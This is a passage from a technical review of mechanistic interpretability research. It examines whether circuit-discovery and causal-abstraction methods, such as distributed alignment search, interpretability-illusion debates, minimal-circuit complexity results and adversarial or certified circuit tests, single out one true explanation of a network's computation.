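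The heads that produced a behaviour could change even late in training, with some performing their function weakly or not at all at later checkpoints while the model's performance held steady. On IOI, Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm nevertheless stayed the same during training and was similar across model sizes. In most of the models, name mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, around when the models learned the task.

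This shows that an algorithm can stay the same during training even when the heads that implement it change. It is only indirect evidence about several circuits in one finished model, because the weights change between checkpoints, whereas two circuits from the same model are subsets of the same weights.

Whether two circuits carry out the same computation also depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. On indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small and Pythia both detect the repeated name and copy the other one, so their algorithms match at that level of detail. They differ if the description includes the effect of each type of head. Heads that suppress repeated predictions make the correct name less likely in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by making the wrong name less likely.

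## Can several algorithms be mapped onto the same network?

Several algorithms can fit the same network, and with a flexible enough alignment map, almost any algorithm that solves the task will fit. In one experiment, a simple algorithm for IOI perfectly matched language models with random weights. Restricting the map to simpler forms removes many such matches, but some misleading ones remain.

Méloux and colleagues found many perfect mappings in XOR networks by assigning whole neurons to variables. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually train the alignment map instead of choosing it from a list.

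### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). In the earlier letter-pair task, the answer is "yes" when P (the first pair matches) and Q (the second pair matches) have the same truth value. Suppose one neuron's activation is P + Q and another's is P − Q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Neither neuron represents P or Q alone, but their sum is 2P and their difference is 2Q, so rotating the axes by 45° separates the variables.

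DAS learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Choose an algorithm and a place in the network where its variables might be, such as the residual stream after a certain layer.
2. Multiply the activations h by a rotation matrix R, giving z = Rh. Reserve some coordinates of z for P and others for Q, and leave the rest unassigned.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Replace P's coordinates in the base with those from the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
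4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network gives the algorithm's answer more often, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
5. Measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on this kind of task in which no sets of whole neurons matched P and Q, but a rotation did. In DAS, the researcher must choose how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number too.

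A perfect alignment can still be misleading about what the network stores. In the original DAS experiments, a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog", aligned perfectly with the network. But the activations for this variable broke down into parts that represented the individual words, so the network may have been storing the two words at that point rather than the relation between them. The equality variables did not break down in this way.

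### Maps of any form

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the alignment map to be any reversible function φ, not only a rotation. They make the swap in φ(h), then use the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations.

They proved that for any algorithm and any network, some φ gives perfect agreement under interchange interventions, provided that:

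- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost surely meet the second if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they argue that in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

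The theorem holds because φ can act as an enormous lookup table. The activations identify the input exactly, so φ's coordinates can include whatever the algorithm would compute from that input. After a swap, the coordinates combine part of one input with part of another, and this combination generally matches no real input. The inverse of φ can therefore convert it into any activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, which means that φ performs all the computation the researcher attributes to the network.

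Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested how well such maps can be learned, using reversible neural networks as φ. In a small network trained on the equality task, linear maps matched P and Q well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which would normally suggest that the variables are in the early layers. Non-linear maps, however, reached near-perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex map had an IIA above 80% even in an untrained network.

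One algorithm, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step, did not fit in practice. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the network seemed to contain the necessary information.

The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size.

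The largest model began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

The results on untrained models show that a perfect IIA from an unrestricted map is no evidence that the model has learned the algorithm. However, when the training and test prompts used different names, the IIA on the test prompts was low. The maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general rule for IOI.

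### What linear maps assume

Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that the network stores each variable along fixed directions in its activations. One argument for this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that later components can easily read information stored this way, because they begin by multiplying their input by a matrix.

The hypothesis doesn't hold for every network. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol as a vector whose direction gives the symbol and whose size gives its position. A single line can therefore hold information about several positions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are less confident in the hypothesis and cite several studies as strong evidence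 that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

A researcher who allows only linear maps may therefore miss a real variable, but allowing any map can lead to finding variables that aren't there. DAS can't easily show which assumption is right, because its results depend on the one chosen. Linear maps improved as Pythia learned IOI, which seems to favor the linear hypothesis, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

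### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a swap along a single direction can be misleading. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is disconnected, since the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0. The third passes x to the output.

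| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source input, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with h₃ from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with h₁ + h₂ from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the swap sets the sum of h₁ and h₂ to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so h₂ becomes 2, a value that no input gives it. The swap uses information from the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, and the output changes exactly as if the researcher had found the variable x.

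Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names in IOI, first in the hidden neurons of the MLP block in layer 8 and then in the residual stream. The block has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the rest of the model. They repeated each swap after removing the disconnected part of the direction. For the residual stream, they counted a part as disconnected if it has no effect on the three main name mover heads.

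| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

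A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the other name on average. In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping all the neurons at once slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is real. They found misleading directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, and they expect to find such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components.

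Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test would also reject h₃, the unit that really carries the number. The part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full change.

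This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. After rescaling, the swap sets the hidden units to 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. Rescaling eliminates the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because its connected part points the same way. The toy network therefore illustrates a dormant pathway well, but it can't show whether the test distinguishes real variables from false ones.

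Wu and colleagues' more general argument, which doesn't depend on that calculation, is that inputs naturally produce some variation that later components ignore, so the direction for a real variable may include a disconnected part. They also point out that the copying network has more than one valid description, since it can be seen as computing x − x + x, much like the cancelling network described earlier.

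They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. In their view, an intervention that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find the variable, since their own studies routinely reach much higher IIA. A large proportional fall in logit difference can also reflect a small change in probability. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference between the two names falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half the difference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

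The two groups largely agree on what happens in the model. Wu and colleagues' own DAS search reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, then co-wrote the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the term "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The groups still disagree about whether a variable counts as part of the model's mechanism if changing it relies on a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate.

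### Linking two unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can arise without a disconnected direction. They invented a false rule of English in which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule. But Pythia-1b has one direction that separates sentences by gender and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can connect them.

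In a simplified version, let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let s control the verb, so that negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". Both sentences start with s = −3. Let the map's two coordinates be g and s − 3g. For the sentence about a man, the second coordinate is −3 + 3 = 0. If the researcher changes g to +1 and holds the second coordinate at 0, s becomes 3, and the model continues with "are". The connection between gender and the verb comes entirely from the choice of coordinates.

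Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make such a connection whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another can steer the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, which can't stretch one direction to produce a larger effect in another. In their experiments, rotations had some effect on the verb but didn't work consistently. Adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates gave strong control over the verb.

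A second case involves a more plausible algorithm. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a variable that records whether to carry a 1. Swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the more flexible map found a direction that seemed to represent it. However, deleting both of the map's coordinates lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other components could have compensated for the loss, but the result suggests that the model barely relies on those coordinates. The team could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary method of addition requires.

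In both cases, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, the two directions were aligned. Comparing the two directions may help researchers recognise false variables, but being perpendicular doesn't prove that they are unrelated in the model's computation.

### Replies and proofs of identifiability

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow. They compare this problem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical object would count as running almost any program. The usual response is to require that the object's parts have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues keep this requirement but argue that the allowed maps must also be suitably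 limited.

Their own example shows how hard it is to set that limit. A circuit for the letter-pair task could compute P and, separately, compute the final answer directly from all four letters, with no component for Q. But Q is true exactly when P and the final answer have the same truth value, so a reversible change of variables turns the circuit into one with P and Q. Changing P in the new description while keeping Q fixed requires altering both components of the original circuit. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether the original circuit should count as implementing the algorithm with P and Q.

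They suggest judging such claims by how well they support prediction and generalisation. This would count against the maps for untrained language models, which failed on new names. It would not necessarily rule out the false grammar rule, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues measured its effects on held-out sentences. Generalisation also doesn't always favour the algorithm with the best match. If a network makes one systematic mistake, an algorithm that includes the mistake will match it perfectly, but a simpler algorithm without the mistake may be more useful for understanding the network.

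Another approach is to check whether an intervention produces activations unlike any the model normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures, such as changes that later components ignore, from those that activate hidden pathways. Such a check would detect the h₂ value of 2 in the copying network. It may not detect the false grammar rule, because the altered activations can resemble those of ordinary plural sentences.

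Some theoretical work tries to establish when an alignment is unique. Sun notes that even a fixed pair of a detailed and a simplified model generally has more than one alignment map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions shows that two models behave alike, but not where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one. Locating the variables requires a further condition that assigns each one its own separate block of the detailed model.

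*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can identify a valid simplified causal model without starting from a researcher's hypothesis, provided the system has a low-rank structure. In such a system, many small parts do similar jobs, as genes or neurons might. The paper doesn't establish that trained language models have this structure.

### Rival accounts of modular addition

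Researchers have also proposed competing algorithms for small networks trained on mathematical tasks, such as modular addition, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compares two algorithms for this task. Both start by placing the numbers a and b on a circle at angles ka and kb, where k sets the spacing. They repeat the calculation for several values of k.

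The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles, giving k(a + b). It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, on the line through the angle k(a + b)/2, so the network must double that angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as

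|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 average to a point in the direction of 2, and doubling the angle gives 4. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle and the score is 0 for every answer. A pizza network must then rely on other values of k. A clock network doesn't have this problem, so a researcher can tell the two apart by their scores on ordinary inputs, without any intervention. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, whereas the clock algorithm needs multiplication.

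These algorithms came from different trained networks, and a more general description may cover both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that each network carries out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 fully determine a number from 0 to 14. In a pizza network for addition modulo 59, one group of neurons responds to numbers about 4 apart. Each group narrows down the possible answers, and the groups together determine the answer.

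The clock and pizza accounts are therefore compatible at this level but predict different scores. Even the more detailed account doesn't explain how the MLP doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* points out that the original evidence for this step came from listing the MLP's outputs for every input, which shows only that the doubling happens.

### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group operation. A harder example uses S₅, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must output the one that has the same effect as performing both in succession.

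*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes that networks solve this with matrices. Each reordering has a matrix, and multiplying two of them gives the matrix for the combined reordering. The network then finds the answer whose matrix matches this product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method resembles the clock. The paper offers four lines of evidence and finds that networks consistently use this method but differ in which matrices they learn.

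*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposes a different algorithm for S₅ and for the corresponding group on six objects. The algorithm sorts the reorderings into sets called cosets, for example by where they send the first object. If the first reordering moves object 1 to position 3 and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, the combined reordering moves object 1 to position 5. Several such facts determine the answer without any matrix multiplication.

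The coset paper reports an early observation that parts of its network concentrated on particular matrix representations, as the first account would suggest. That observation fits both accounts, so it doesn't favor either. The paper recommends treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tries to combine the accounts and test them with proofs. Its own account uses sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. A good explanation should make it possible to prove that a network is accurate without running all 14,400 input pairs for S₅. For example, if a neuron responds identically to every member of a coset, the proof needs to check only one member. If the explanation doesn't specify something, the proof must assume the worst case for it.

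The proofs based on the combined account gave a useful guarantee of accuracy for most of the trained networks, while those based on cosets alone did not. The combined account therefore captures more of what makes these networks accurate, a difference that a researcher might miss by checking only whether each account fits the observed activations. The coset account could still be correct but incomplete, because such an explanation would fail in the same way.

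## Can stricter tests single out one circuit?

Stricter tests rule out many circuits, but researchers have not shown that any test leaves exactly one in a trained language model. Proposed remedies include requiring the smallest circuit and training models whose circuits should be simpler.

### Is the smallest circuit unique?

A natural rule is to prefer the smallest circuit that works, but a search can stop at a circuit that only looks minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a network of six components. Each takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the network combines the components' outputs with XOR.

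| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so the full network outputs x₂. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 also output x₂ on every input. The paper's four grades of minimality narrow these down to different degrees:

| Grade | Requirement | Circuits that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
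| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks the circuit | 16 | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | 8 | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | 5 | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit anywhere works | 1 | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks if any one component is removed, but it still works without both v₂ and v₃ because they cancel. Removing components one at a time can't reveal this. The five subset-minimal circuits are v₁ alone and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Some share no components, such as the pair v₂ and v₄ and the pair v₃ and v₅.

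This example has a single smallest circuit, but ties are possible. In the earlier toy OR gate, each branch is a perfectly faithful circuit with one edge. The smallest circuit can also be misleading. A researcher who found v₁ would conclude that the other components don't matter, yet flipping the output of any one of them flips the full network's answer.

Greedy pruning is guaranteed to reach a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. A component that can't be removed at one step then can't become removable later. The six-component network isn't monotonic, since adding v₂ to the faithful circuit {v₁} breaks it. Language models are unlikely to be monotonic either, because some of their components make the right answer less likely. Even monotonicity wouldn't make the result unique, since the OR gate is monotonic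 and has more than one minimal circuit.

### How hard is the smallest circuit to find?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the difficulty of searching for circuits grows with network size. Their proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons in which each node is a single neuron, and most of the searches use zero ablation.

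Finding a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that reproduces the network's output on one particular input is an NP-complete problem. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a disagreement on any of them.

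Approximation doesn't help much. If NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Counting the circuits that work, and so finding out how many alternatives a given circuit has, is also intractable in general.

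Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. If we remove a network's components one at a time in any fixed order, some single removal must break the behaviour, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. A binary search can locate such a removal in about 15 tests for a graph with as many edges as GPT-2 small. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, but it may contain any number of unnecessary parts. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to finding such circuits, which would help explain why its circuits contain superfluous edges and vary with its settings.

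These are worst-case results, and a trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also show that the single-input version can be converted into a standard logic problem for which good software exists.

Another option is to look for a necessary circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as a set of neurons that includes at least one neuron from every circuit that works. Ablating the whole set disables all of them. In the OR gate, the two branches together form such a set. Finding a small necessary circuit is also intractable.

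*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the same idea to search for the smallest circuit. It calls a set of components a blocking set if every working circuit must include at least one of them. When faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest circuit. In small image models, the researchers listed blocking sets of up to three components, which gave a lower limit on circuit size. Some of the circuits they found were exactly this size, so no smaller ones exist. This method doesn't choose between equally small circuits, since either branch of the OR gate satisfies its only blocking set. But the full list of blocking sets is the same whichever branch a researcher picks, so it describes the network better than either circuit does.

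### Statistical tests of published circuits

Researchers can also ask whether a circuit that they already have meets a stricter standard. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three demanding tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the prompts (between 40% and 60%) and lower on the rest.
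- **Independence.** After the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Each edge should matter more than at least 90% of the edges in random paths added to the circuit.

They applied these to six circuits, two of which came from models compiled with Tracr.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
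| Tracr, proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four circuits from trained models passed three of twelve tests in total, and the two of these circuits from GPT-2 small passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

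The equivalence test is an odd measure of similarity because it ignores how large each difference is. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit passes unless the data show a flaw, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real one.

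Two milder tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

These comparisons show that the published circuits aren't arbitrary, but they don't rule out competing circuits. A random set of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small would almost certainly fail at IOI, yet Chen and colleagues searched for accurate circuits of about that size and found 20. All 20 would probably beat random circuits easily.

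Strangely, resample-ablating the whole model did less damage on IOI and Greater-Than than resample-ablating only the circuit. This fits the earlier finding that the other heads push toward the wrong name on IOI once the circuit is missing. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Searching for prompts that break a circuit

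An average score can hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such prompts. For each of three published circuits, they ran all million pairings of 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, using resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

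| Circuit | Mean KL | 95th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 3.77 | 5.31 |

Even the average divergence for IOI, 5.15, is poor. The divergence would be that high if, for example, the full model were certain of "Mary" and the circuit assigned it a probability of 0.6%.

The IOI prompts on which the circuit did worst often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may be dormant in most contexts and active in romantic ones. The prompts used only eight objects, so testing other objects might reveal further failures. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases had the same corrupted prompt, a function definition with a parameter named "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" in these cases, although the word didn't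 appear in the ordinary prompt.

The Greater-Than circuit did better. Its worst cases combined a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with the early year 01, which leaves nearly all of them. Even in the ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's.

This test was stricter than the one the IOI circuit was designed for. The original corrupted prompts changed only the names, but these could also change the object and the place. Everything outside the circuit then carried information about a different scene, and KL divergence includes any effect of this on the predictions, even if it is unrelated to the names. Some of the divergence may therefore come from parts of the model that have nothing to do with choosing a name.

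The choice of measure also affects the prompts on which a circuit looks worst. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored circuits on single prompts by dividing the circuit's error by the full model's change in output between the clean and corrupted prompts. On one subject–verb prompt, this relative error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but around 80 for a larger one. Extreme scores came mostly from dividing by a change that was close to zero. The absolute error tended to be smaller on those prompts.

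Adversarial prompts could help to choose between circuits with equal average scores if, for example, only one of them fails on prompts about necklaces. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest including the worst-case score in the circuit search. They tested only one circuit for each task, so we don't know how many competing circuits would pass such a test. About 1,300 independent samples are enough to put a fairly reliable limit on the 95th percentile of divergence, but sampling can't establish the true worst case, because a rare prompt could have a higher divergence than any yet seen.

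### Proofs that cover every input in a range

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* places a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feeds both the same input. Verification software then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, for any input within a small distance of the original inputs. Sampling can't guarantee this because it checks only some of those inputs. The pruning procedure removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

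They compared this method with ordinary pruning, which checks only sampled inputs, on 100 batches of images for each of four small vision models. The components were neurons in the MNIST model and convolutional filters in the others.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that stayed within tolerance | Average size, ordinary | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
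| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Ordinary pruning took less than a second, but its circuits mostly failed under small changes to the input. Protecting against this required only a few more components.

A second kind of proof shows that a circuit still works when the components outside it are set to the activations produced by any input in a chosen range. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard in only 33% to 63% of cases. The test makes the choice of ablation value less arbitrary, but the researcher still has to choose the range.

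Current verification software can't handle large models, so these guarantees don't yet extend to language models like those in the IOI experiments. The guarantees also don't make a circuit unique. All five subset-minimal circuits in the six-component network match the full network on every possible input, so no proof about outputs could distinguish them.

### Testing more outputs and more inputs

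Scoring the full output distribution made Edge Pruning's circuits more alike, but it still left more than one. Testing inputs outside the task can also distinguish circuits that agree on the task's own inputs. Suppose one circuit computes |a − b| and another computes a + b − 2ab. Both give the XOR of a and b when each is 0 or 1, but when both are 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. A researcher could run the full network on this input and reject any circuit whose output differs from the network's.

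The XOR task doesn't define a correct output for an input such as 0.5. If the network was trained only on 0s and 1s, its response to 0.5 may depend on accidents of training, such as the starting weights. A circuit should still reproduce that response if the aim is to describe the whole network. But if the aim is to explain how the network computes XOR, a circuit might fail on 0.5 only because it lacks parts that never matter for XOR. Researchers therefore need to decide which inputs an explanation should cover before they reject circuits for failing on inputs like 0.5.

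Interventions provide information that outputs alone can't. In the six-component network, overwriting v₂ shows that the full network depends on it, even though v₁ can do the task alone. But interventions also have limits, since an unrestricted alignment map can make almost any algorithm fit the network.

### Keeping what repeated searches agree on

If one search can return an arbitrary edge, a researcher might run many and keep only the edges that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping those selected in most runs, and a similar rule worked well in their copying task.

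Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn such voting into a formal guarantee. Their method has three steps:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the circuit search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if the searches select it in more than a share τ of runs, and reject it if they omit it in more than a share τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

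With 99.9% confidence, a decision to keep or reject a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the settings for image models, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. The largest r that Anani and colleagues report is 59, which requires deleting more than 98.8% of the examples in each run. It is therefore practical only with large datasets.

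In GPT-2 small, they used EAP-IG as the underlying search. Their most accurate IOI circuit kept 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG's kept 30%, and both were 100% accurate. For Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. Voting removed many edges the task didn't need. But 12.9% is about 4,200 edges, roughly four times as many as in the IOI circuits Chen and colleagues found with learned masks. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a stable circuit clearly doesn't have to be the smallest.

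The guarantee covers the search procedure and doesn't show that the circuit is unique. Voting is good at removing noise, but it handles real alternatives badly. If ACDC always tests the left branch of an OR gate first, it keeps the right one in all 1,000 runs, so the right branch gets a certificate although the left would work equally well. If the order is random, each branch appears in about half the runs, so the vote excludes both and the resulting circuit doesn't work.

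Méloux and colleagues propose reporting the variation instead of using a vote to remove it. They recommend that researchers routinely rerun the search on resampled prompts and publish the circuit with measures of its stability, much as pollsters report a margin of error. They also separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of new settings, because a search can be stable under one but not the other.

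Better estimates of each activation's effect can reduce the noise at its source. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient over a series of steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. Wu and colleagues instead weight the gradient at each step by how much the activation changes during that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG scores it 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while their method scores it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is its actual effect on the output.

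The comparison used four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task, in models that included GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8b. Circuits from the new method overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

However, the circuit can depend on the sentence template. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

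The overlaps alone can't establish that conclusion, since circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. But Wu and colleagues describe a case where the difference mattered. They patched one prompt using a circuit found on another, to encourage plural verbs, and the model favored singular verbs instead. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, but this assumes that each prompt has only one circuit.

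### Models with a known circuit

Benchmarks with known answers might show which search methods find the right circuit. Compiled models provide the clearest answers, because a program determines their weights. Both Tracr circuits that Shi and colleagues examined passed every test. But even in compiled models, the correct edges can depend on which ablation is used, as they do in the X-Proportion model.

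A planted circuit also isn't necessarily the only correct answer. Suppose a designer builds the six-component network with v₂ and v₄ as the intended circuit. A search that returned v₁ would score zero, although v₁ gives the right output on every input and is smaller. The designer would have to show that no other circuit passes the same test before treating the planted one as the only answer. An exhaustive search could do this for a very small model. Compiled models may have fewer alternative circuits than trained ones because they contain little besides the program, but this also makes them less useful for studying redundancy.

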